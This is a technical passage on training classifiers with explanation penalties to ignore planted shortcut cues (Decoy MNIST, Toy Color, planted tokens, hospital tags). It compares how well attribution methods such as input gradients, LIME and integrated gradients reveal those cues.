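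Familiarity with the test pictures can distort these comparisons as well. Sufficiency, one of the training objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues compare, also trains the network on objects against the average background. The object-only test uses the same kind of pictures, which the unguided network has never seen. Sufficiency could thus raise object-only accuracy, and with it $\Phi$, partly by giving the network practice with such pictures. The randomised-cue test avoids this problem because it uses complete pictures, so a gain on both tests is better evidence than a gain in $\Phi$ alone.

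### Choosing the penalty weight

All of these measures apply to a finished model, but experimenters must first choose the strength of the explanation penalty, $\lambda$. They usually train with several values and keep the model with the highest accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the same planted cue, this method favours models that rely on it. On Decoy MNIST, a network that ignored the squares might score about 96 per cent on such data, as the network of Ross and colleagues did on plain MNIST, while a network that relied on them might score more than 99 per cent and so be selected.

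Ross and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest a rule that does not use validation accuracy. They recommend raising $\lambda$ until the explanation penalty, multiplied by $\lambda$, is about as large as the ordinary classification loss. For most of their experiments, this meant a $\lambda$ of 1,000. In their tests, accuracy was highest in this region, and changing $\lambda$ by a factor of ten made little difference. The rule requires a mask but no data in which the correlation is broken, so someone with only the original training set could follow it.

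Dembinsky and colleagues instead tried five weights, from 0.05 to 1, and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the randomised-cue test set. (In an appendix, they describe tuning on the validation set.) Choosing on the test set shows what each training objective can achieve with a well-chosen weight, and it treats all the objectives alike. But a practitioner who had such a test set would already know what the shortcut was and have data without it.

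Choosing $\lambda$ on the same images used for the reported result also makes the result look somewhat better than it is. If $\lambda$ had no effect and chance alone gave each of the five accuracies a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the five would exceed the true value by about 0.6 points on average. That error hardly matters for a ten-point gain, but it could account for a large part of a one-point gain.

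For penalties on attributions, the range of $\lambda$ may instead have been too low. Dembinsky and colleagues found that their penalty on attribution outside the object ranged from about the size of the classification loss to a hundred times smaller, especially for the transformer. Where it was a hundred times smaller, the rule of Ross and colleagues would give a $\lambda$ of about 100, far above the maximum of 1. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range sufficient because even small weights changed the explanations and larger ones added little. However, a stronger penalty might still have changed the predictions, even though the explanations had stopped changing.

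Heo and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight of the gradient penalty, on their version of Decoy MNIST. Accuracy was 39.2 per cent at 5, 64.1 at 10 and 49.1 at 20, and then stayed between 48 and 50 up to 1,000. The peak at 10 may not be real, because the paper gives identical accuracy, worst-group accuracy and standard deviations for an unrelated method. Without it, the results are consistent with Ross and colleagues' claim that the exact value of $\lambda$ matters little over a wide range. But no value of $\lambda$ produced the 72.5 per cent that Heo and colleagues report for the penalty in their main comparison, where they also tuned weight decay, a separate term that keeps the network's weights small.

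For a separable cue, a practitioner with masks could create the missing validation data by swapping the marked regions between images. But they could also train on the swapped images, which might make the penalty unnecessary. For an entangled cue, such as a tint over the whole picture, masks cannot be used for this swap, and a rule like that of Ross and colleagues may be the only guide for choosing $\lambda$.

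## Whether attribution methods show the planted cue

The penalty weight $\lambda$ multiplies an attribution. If a network uses the planted cue but the attribution on it is close to zero, the penalty has little effect even when $\lambda$ is very large. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues explained their network with input gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input, and both methods highlighted the grey square. But a uniform square in a black corner is an especially easy cue to show on a heat map. Tests with other cues and other networks have had much more mixed results.

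### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets with two labels each: single sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of rule:

- With a single token, "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text.
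- With an ordered pair, both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

Suppose that label 1 means "positive". Under the ordered-pair rule, this invented review is positive, whatever its words say:

> A #1 slow start and a #0 worse ending.

To build the training data, Bastings and colleagues picked texts at random, inserted the tokens at random positions and relabelled the texts by the rule. These extra texts made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token was not enough to predict it. In the accuracy check described earlier, networks trained on the mixture followed the planted rule almost perfectly. Learning the rule lowered their accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

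An attribution method then ranks the words of each synthetic text. If the rule has $k$ tokens, the method's precision is the share of the top $k$ places that go to them, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

If the two highest scores in the review above went to "#1" and "worse", its precision would be 0.5.

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Both represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for one word is also a list, and it has to become a single score. One option is to take the length of the list as a vector, and another is to take the mean of its entries. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's own numbers. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input,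 then multiplies by the difference between the two. On the short review sentences, the methods had the following precision, in per cent:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient, mean | 28 | 23 | 28 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
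| Gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

The best method for one network can be among the worst for the other. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token rules. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. A method that does well on a simple rule can also do badly on a harder one. On full-length reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 100 per cent for the LSTM when the rule was a single token, but 35 per cent when it was a token in context. LIME was the most consistent method, though it also did worse on the two-token rules.

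Small choices within a method matter as much as the choice of method. The first two rows of the table use the same gradients, but for BERT the precision falls from 99 to 41 per cent when the score is the mean of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. A penalty on the mean could therefore be close to zero even when the gradient on the cue is large. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the zero baseline with the model's mask token raised precision on the single-token rule from 29 to 71 per cent.

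A precision near 50 per cent on a two-token rule often means that one token is at the top of the ranking and the other is far down. When the LSTM was tested on the ordered pair, a ranking by gradient length had to be followed for 15 words on average to find both tokens, in texts of about 20 words. This ranking may have been right about the LSTM, because both tokens are in every synthetic test text, and a network that used only the first indicator token could also score 100 per cent. The training data includes ordinary texts with a single token, which discourage such a rule, but the accuracy check does not include them. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

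A penalty depends on the size of the scores, which a ranking leaves out. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradient of a confident network's probability, but it is the same for every word in a text, so it doesn't change the ranking. Bastings and colleagues found that removing the factor, by using the network's raw output instead of its probability, made no difference to the precision of the gradient's length. But when $p$ is 0.999, the factor makes a penalty on the squared gradient about a million times smaller, so the cue can rank first and still add almost nothing to the loss.

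### Cues that the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who does not know the cue. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

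To check reliance, they took images without the cue that the network had assigned to some other class, and added the cue. If more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. A network counted as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched, for every cue and every class. They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For input gradients and the hospital tag, the results were:

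| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: network that relies on the tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tagged image: normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Untagged image: network that relies on the tag, against a normal network | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Someone who suspects the tag can test an image that contains it, but the gradient map is a poor guide to whether the network uses the tag. The top row suggests that the map highlights the tag fairly well for a network that uses it. For a normal network, the map highlights the tag almost as well, and on the dog pictures even better. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, had the highest score for detecting the tag on hands, at 0.81, but also the highest false-alarm score, at 0.61.

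Someone who does not suspect the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem in this case. Their result for input gradients is less clear, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. However, separately trained networks may well have different maps even when neither uses a cue, and a practitioner rarely has a normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favourably that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Even so, when two sets of maps measurably differ, a person looking at only one set may not notice anything wrong.

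The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect. On the hand images, the four attribution methods scored between 0.13 and 0.21 for similarity to the ideal map, even when the image contained the blur. Another table in the same paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so this finding needs some caution. The two sets of values for the tag are much closer.

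Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the network's predictions, and answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for networks that relied on a cue were:

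| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | 3 | 3 |
| The training images with the most influence on the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Telling them about the cues did not change the median. Only the participants who had TCAV scores and knew about the cues rejected the network. TCAV needs example images of the suspected cue, so it cannot help someone who has not thought of the cue.

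### Cues that stand out anyway

Given the false alarms in these maps, a highlighted cue may reveal little about the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In a balanced set, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. A third set had no watermark.

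The networks trained on the uneven set used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 92 per cent on test data with the same imbalance to 79 per cent on balanced data, while the networks trained on balanced data scored about 89 per cent on both. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, for all five attribution methods and all three kinds of training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while training on the uneven rather than the balanced set explained 2 to 3 per cent. The ratio was slightly higher for networks that had learned the shortcut,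 but the difference was far too small to identify those networks from a map. An edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar maps.

Part of this probably follows from how some of the methods calculate their scores. Gradient times input multiplies by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black (0), both methods give a black pixel a score of zero, however strongly the network depends on it. In Decoy MNIST, the square has the value 255 on images of the digit 0 and 30 on images of the digit 9. With the same gradient on both, gradient times input scores the first square 8.5 times as high as the second, and a penalty on the squared score is about 72 times as large.

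Clark and colleagues tested the role of pixel values by reversing the coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and training new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate. But the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area for two of the methods in all three kinds of training, and for integrated gradients in two of the three. Deconvolution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the network by special rules, still gave the watermark more attribution. If attributions depend on brightness or edges, that would also help explain why a blur, which removes edges, is hard to see in a map.

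These results support only limited conclusions about explanation penalties. Clark and colleagues used one type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, and they did not test plain input gradients, which are not multiplied by the pixel value. The extra attribution may also be partly correct. Networks trained without watermarks scored 90 per cent on ordinary pictures and 87 per cent on balanced data with watermarks, so the watermark had some effect on their predictions. A network trained on balanced data may also use the watermark's pixels to discount the watermark, which would not be a shortcut.

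### Tests in which the cue does show

Some more recent tests have had better results, partly because they compare the cue with something similar that the model has no reason to use. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews, one only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in just 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, but replacing the original names in positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, from 84 to 54 per cent.

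Eshuijs and colleagues then scored the planted name and a random name of the same length and gender in the same 1,000 reviews. A method that highlights any name, because names stand out, would give both similar scores. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did, and a new method separated them better than LIME. The new method finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) that push the answer towards one label, and traces their output back to the words. Misleading names lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but by only 6 when these heads were switched off, so much of the shortcut did depend on them. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying this same shortcut, and they leave open whether it would work as well on others.

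Another approach is to edit the input until the prediction changes. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to classifiers that take both a picture and a text. Generative models propose small edits, and the method measures how far restoring the original picture or the original text brings back the old prediction. It then flags inputs where the balance between picture and text is unusual. The cue was a marker of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a digit image in one test, where it indicated the digit 0, and a hospital marker on chest X-rays in another, where it indicated an abnormal result. The method's score for distinguishing inputs where the classifier relied on the cue from inputs where it didn't was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays, where 1 is perfect. The edited region also overlapped closely with the marker.

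The digit marker appeared in only 2 per cent of inputs and the hospital marker in 6 per cent. This rarity helps a method that looks for unusual cases. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may look typical. In Decoy MNIST every image has a square, so no image would be unusual for having one.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, also measure attribution by changing the input. They cover the part of a picture that shows a concept, such as eyeglasses, and record how the prediction changes. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.62 with reference values, compared with 0.03 to 0.32 for TCAV. However, they planted no cue, and the reference values in this comparison also came from covering the concept, which favours their method. They note that the method does not work for concepts with no particular location in a picture, such as lighting. The same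 limitation would apply to a colour cast.

Methods that change the input come close to measuring the model's reliance on a cue, which is probably why they do well. But they are hard to use in a penalty, which has to be calculated for every example at every training step. Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model 3,000 times to explain one text with LIME. The input gradient takes little enough compute to use in a penalty, but its results are less consistent.

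### Three failures and their effect on a penalty

An attribution method can give a score near zero to a cue that the model uses. The penalty is then already near its minimum and does little to change the model, while training continues to favour the shortcut because it lowers the classification loss. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ can help only if the score is small but not zero. A cue can also rank low because its score is large and negative, in which case a penalty on squared scores would still act on it.

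A method can also highlight a cue that the model does not use. The penalty then pushes the model to change when it does not need to. This may do little harm if the cue is separable from the object, but if the two are entangled, the penalty can remove useful features. The map may also keep highlighting the cue after successful training, as it did with the planted box in the cross-counting experiment of Viviano and colleagues. An experimenter who trusted the map might then raise $\lambda$ further and damage the model for no benefit.

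In the remaining case, the map contains the cue but a person does not recognise it as a cue. This does not affect the penalty once there is a mask, because a computer calculates the penalty. Experimenters who plant a cue know the mask from the start, so their results leave out the step that people in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trouble with. In practice, someone has to notice the cue before they can mark it as irrelevant. Marking the object instead avoids this, since everything outside the object then counts as irrelevant, but it does not help when the cue also covers the object.

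A clean map, meaning one with little attribution on the cue, is much weaker evidence after training with a penalty than before. Suppose that half of a large group of networks use a planted cue. After ordinary training, let the map be clean for 10 per cent of the networks that use the cue and for 80 per cent of those that do not. The chance that a network with a clean map uses the cue is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.11.$$

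Now suppose that training penalises this same map, so that it becomes clean for 95 per cent of the networks that still use the cue and for all of the others. If half of the networks still use the cue, the chance is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.49.$$

The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the penalty makes nearly all the maps clean. If the penalty works, fewer than half of the networks will still use the cue, but the maps cannot show this. A map from an attribution method that the training did not penalise would be somewhat better evidence. It may have the same weaknesses, though, because gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are all computed from input gradients, which the penalty has reduced.

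## Penalising input gradients on the planted cue

The explanation penalty dates from 2017, when Ross and colleagues used input gradients to train networks to ignore chosen features. Drucker and Le Cun had already penalised input gradients in 1992, showing that making a network less sensitive to all of its inputs can improve its accuracy on new data. Ross and colleagues added a mask that limits the penalty to features people consider irrelevant. They also tested two of their trained networks on data where the planted cue no longer predicted the label, so those results do not depend on heat maps.

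### The penalty step by step

The mask $A$ has one row for each training example and one column for each input feature. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the network's probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for each class $k$.
2. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities, and differentiate the sum with respect to each input feature.
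3. Keep the derivatives at the masked features, square them and add them up.
4. Multiply the result by the penalty weight $\lambda$ and add it to the classification loss.
5. Adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the total.

The full loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

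where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

Each example has its own row in the mask, so the penalty can target the grey square even when it appears in a different corner in each example. An unannotated example gets a row of zeros and contributes only to the other terms of the loss. If every entry in the mask is 1, the penalty covers the whole input, and Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that the method is then nearly the same as the 1992 method.

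The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant pixels but doesn't enlarge those on relevant ones. A clear picture of a 7 should still be classified as a 7 when one of its pixels gets slightly darker, so a small gradient on the digit is often correct. No term in the loss therefore specifically rewards using the digit. Relying on the square increases the penalty, so the network can lower its classification loss only by finding something else that predicts the label, which in Decoy MNIST can only be the digit.

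Speed was a major reason for choosing input gradients. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds to explain one prediction with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with gradients. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with gradients. They measured these times on a laptop and give them only as a rough guide.

Training with the penalty still takes more computation than ordinary training. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. This mixed second derivative describes how the input gradient changes when a weight changes. The usual technique is double backpropagation, in which the software works backwards through the network to get the input gradient and then differentiates that whole calculation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*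 (2019) explains that any loss containing a derivative with respect to the input requires this technique.

### The penalty for a model with two features

The star-and-moon model from the introduction has a shape feature $s$ and a cue $c$, and its probability of "star" is $p = \sigma(w_s s + w_c c)$. With two classes, the sum of the log-probabilities is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, so the penalty on the cue is

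$$\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big]\right)^2 = \lambda\,(1-2p)^2\,w_c^2.$$

Take a picture of a star with $s = c = 1$, and compare two sets of weights:

| Model | $w_s$ | $w_c$ | $p$ | Classification loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on the cue | 1 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 | $8.36\,\lambda$ |
| Relies only on the shape | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 |

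Both models give the same answer with the same confidence, so the classification loss cannot favour either. The penalty favours the second.

Without the logarithms, a penalty on the gradient of $p$ itself would almost vanish for models this confident. With them, the factor $(1-2p)^2$ is 0.93 and approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident. The penalty's weakness is that it is zero for a completely undecided model, however large $w_c$ is. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they performed best in practice, and found that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

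For the first model, the derivative of the penalty is $6.19\,\lambda$ with respect to $w_c$ and $0.61\,\lambda$ with respect to $w_s$, so the penalty pushes both weights down during training. The classification loss pushes both up with a strength of 0.018. When $\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty is stronger than the classification loss for the cue (0.062 against 0.018) but weaker for the shape (0.006 against 0.018), so the model shifts from the cue to the shape, as intended. When $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty is stronger for both, and the model at first reduces its use of the shape too, because a less confident model has a smaller penalty. The penalty's effect on $w_s$ disappears once $w_c$ reaches zero, but it shows how a penalty on one feature can weaken another that nobody has masked.

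### Changing the rule on Toy Color

Toy Color is a dataset of 5 by 5 pixel images that a network can classify by checking either whether the four corners match or whether three pixels in the top row all differ. Unguided networks always learned the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues penalised input gradients on the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead.

Accuracy cannot show whether the network has switched rules, because both rules are right on every image. Ross and colleagues therefore looked at the gradients on 1,000 test images. They selected the components at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one, and counted how many were in the corners and how many in the top row. As they raised $\lambda$ and masked more examples, the large gradients moved from the corners to the top row. Over a wide range of settings, the network seemed to use a mixture of the two rules. This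 evidence comes from the same gradients that the penalty acts on. Ross and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would use images that satisfy only one of the rules.

Their experiment with smaller training sets gives some behavioural evidence that the penalty made the network drop the corner rule. When they masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, whereas the unguided network needed almost 10,000. When they masked only the corners, accuracy was lower than without guidance until the training set was large enough. They suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4. A network that still used the corner rule would have been less likely to need more data, though a penalty can also slow learning in other ways.

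### Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST

In Iris-Cancer, the table that joins tumour and flower measurements, accuracy can show which measurements the network uses. Ross and colleagues split the table's 100 rows at random 350 times, each time training on two thirds of them and testing on the rest. A single split would be unreliable, because one error among about 33 test rows changes the accuracy by 3 percentage points.

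The unguided network's average accuracy dropped from 92 to 81 per cent without the flower columns in the test rows. Ross and colleagues then masked those columns in every training row. The resulting networks had almost exactly the same test accuracy with the flower columns as without them.

For Decoy MNIST, the mask marked the 16 pixels of the square in each training image. The penalty raised accuracy on random shades from 55 to 96 per cent, the same as this architecture reached on plain MNIST. This suggests that the penalised network made little use of the square. Under the simple model of reliance used earlier, a network that followed the square on a tenth of the images and read the digit with 96 per cent accuracy on the rest would have scored about 87 per cent.

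In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) repeated the test with a network that had one hidden layer of 512 units. The gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 63.9 to 92.2 per cent, and accuracy on the worst group from 22.4 to 85.4 per cent. A stricter version of the penalty, which also limits the gradient when the masked pixels take nearby values, reached 97.0 per cent on average. The ordinary penalty therefore recovered most but not all of the accuracy this network could reach.

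Part of that gain may come from weight decay. Ghitu and colleagues trained their unguided network without regularisation but combined their gradient penalty with weight decay, so the comparison changes two things at once. When they kept the weight decay fixed and reduced the share of images with masks, accuracy on Decoy MNIST did not change. They suspect that weight decay controls reliance on the cue more than the penalty does, or is at least necessary to control it. The 2017 result is less open to this objection, because Ross and colleagues used the same small amount of weight decay in all their experiments. The mask must then account for the rise from 55 to 96 per cent, although the penalty might have worked less well without weight decay.

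### How many masks it takes

Masks for a planted cue can be generated automatically, but in practice someone has to draw the masks. On Toy Color, Ross and colleagues needed masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data, to change the network's rule. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 were enough, or 0.2 per cent.

Arithmetic suggests why the makeup of the batches matters. With 256 examples per batch and masks for 0.2 per cent of the data, about 60 per cent of random batches contain no annotated example, so only the classification loss and weight decay affect the network in those steps. With masks for 5 per cent, an average batch contains about 13 annotated examples. Putting annotated examples in every batch keeps the penalty active throughout training and gives each of the 50 masks much more influence.

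Bekkemoen and Langseth got a similar result on their version of Decoy MNIST. They trained their Bayesian network on the biased images for one pass, then for 17 more with masks for 189 randomly chosen training images, about 0.4 per cent. Accuracy with random shades rose from 72.5 to 97.0 per cent, close to the 98.7 per cent it reached without squares. Instead of penalising gradients, they pushed the network's internal activations in the marked regions towards zero, which avoids the second derivative. They report no network trained for the 17 extra passes without masks, so some of the gain may come from longer training, though more training on a perfectly predictive cue would not normally teach a network to ignore it.

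These small numbers probably depend on how uniform the cue is. The grey squares are all the same size and come in only ten shades, so a few masks cover nearly all the cases. Bekkemoen and Langseth also masked the backgrounds of 1,012 photographs of dogs and cats, 4.5 per cent of their training data, and accuracy rose only from 88.6 to 89.4 per cent. They note that this dataset has no obvious irrelevant feature that recurs across pictures, so there was less to correct and each mask was less relevant to the other pictures.

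Ghitu and colleagues, however, found that the gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST fell quickly as they removed masks. They also reduced the weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, so it is unclear which reduction caused the drop.

### Find another explanation

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for people who have no masks, called "find another explanation". It builds the mask from the network's own gradients:

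1. Train a network without a mask.
2. For each training example, mark the features with the largest gradients, such as those at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with these features masked.
4. Add the features that the new network relies on to the mask, and repeat.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

The result is a series of networks that should make their predictions for different reasons. An expert then inspects them and chooses one.

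On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. With both sets of pixels masked, the third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected if no other rule exists. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower columns. Later networks had smaller gradients on those columns, with lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the accuracy of plain MNIST without anyone having marked the squares. The gradients in later networks were spread more evenly over the image and often made more sense. For example, brightening pixels along a digit's characteristic strokes raised the probability of that digit. But by the last repetition, some networks had started to use the squares again.

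This return probably happens because the mask only grows. As it covers more of the digit, the square loses its disadvantage because the penalty now applies to the other features too. Ross notes that the mask can eventually fill the whole input, and the penalty then no longer favours one feature over another. More repetitions are therefore not always better. To know when to stop, the expert must recognise the shortcut in the explanations or have test data in which the shortcut fails.

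The procedure can also fail at the start. Ross describes a dataset with two features in which one class has positive values for both and the other has negative values for both. Either feature alone would do. But the first network usually draws a diagonal boundary that uses both features equally, so the mask covers everything after one round. Ross's remedy is to train several networks at once and penalise the similarity of their input gradients $v$ and $w$:

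$$\text{sim}(v, w) = \frac{(v^{\top}w)^2}{(v^{\top}v)(w^{\top}w) + 10^{-6}}.$$

If two networks both have the gradient $(1,1)$, their similarity is about 1. If their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it is 0, so the penalty is lower when each network uses a different feature. On this small dataset, joint training produced the two separate boundaries.

### Why a corner square is the easy case

Ross concludes that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The results on Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer support this because the tests changed the cue itself. If the penalty had altered only the gradients, the network would still have classified many 7s as 3s when they had the shade of a 3. But the loss does not guarantee this result in general, because it penalises gradients only at the training points, and a gradient can be zero there even though the network still relies on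 the cue.

These datasets also suited the penalty very well, because the masks are exact and the cues are separable. A network can therefore stop using everything under the mask and lose almost no information it needs.

Masks drawn by people or by segmentation software are less accurate. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged the masks for their stricter penalty, on Decoy MNIST and on skin images with a planted coloured patch. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most, because they then covered useful pixels too. Moving them also lowered accuracy, while shrinking them made little difference. Ross and colleagues say they penalise masked features softly instead of deleting them because masks may contain such errors. But their own masks were exact, so their results do not show that a soft penalty works better than deletion when masks contain errors.

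The penalty is harder to use successfully when the cue is closer to the evidence. With it, accuracy reached at most 72.5 per cent on Heo and colleagues' half-image version of Decoy MNIST, and no pixel mask can isolate the colour cue in Rieger and colleagues' ColorMNIST images. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find it hard to specify a mask when individual features mean nothing to them, as with single pixels or the numbers that represent a word.

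## Penalising other kinds of explanation

The explanation penalty can use any differentiable attribution, so researchers have tried alternatives to the input gradient. Some wanted to penalise reliance on cues that a pixel mask cannot isolate, such as the colour of a digit. Others wanted a more reliable attribution or less computation.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues penalise a score called contextual decomposition, and name their method contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). The user chooses a group of features, which can be a single pixel or a whole region. For each class, the method splits the network's output $g(x)$, before its conversion to a probability, into two parts:

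$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the part credited to the chosen features and $\gamma$ is the remainder. Software calculates both parts layer by layer, and at every layer they must add up to the ordinary output. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, give these rules for image networks:

- A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights does so separately for the two parts. It divides its bias, the constant it adds, in proportion to the absolute size of the two results.
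- A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns $\beta$ into $\text{ReLU}(\beta)$. The new remainder is $\text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$.
- A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, keeps both parts of that value.

Take an invented network with two pixels, $a = b = 1$, three hidden units and no biases. Its output is $h_1 - h_2 - h_3$, which equals twice the smaller of the two pixel values. The output is therefore high only when both pixels are bright, as they might be along a stroke of a digit. If the chosen group is pixel $a$ alone, the split is:

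| Unit | Value | Part from $a$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(b-a)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Pixels $a$ and $b$ each get a score of 0, but if the chosen group contains both, its score is 2. A second network that adds the pixels also outputs 2, but each pixel alone scores 1. A penalty on the scores of single pixels would therefore affect the second network but not the first.

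A gradient penalty on both pixels would do the opposite. If $b$ is slightly brighter than $a$, the first network's gradients are 2 and 0, and the second's are 1 and 1. The sums of their squares are 4 and 2, so the penalty is larger for the first network, which uses the two pixels together.

The full loss of CDEP is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \rVert_1,$$

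where $S$ is a chosen group of features in example $i$ and $t$ is the score that the user wants it to have. For a planted square, the group is the square and the target is zero. For ColorMNIST, where each digit class has its own colour in training, each group is a single pixel. Penalising every pixel in every image would be expensive, so Rieger and colleagues sample a few for each batch, mostly from places where digits tend to have ink.

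### Expected gradients

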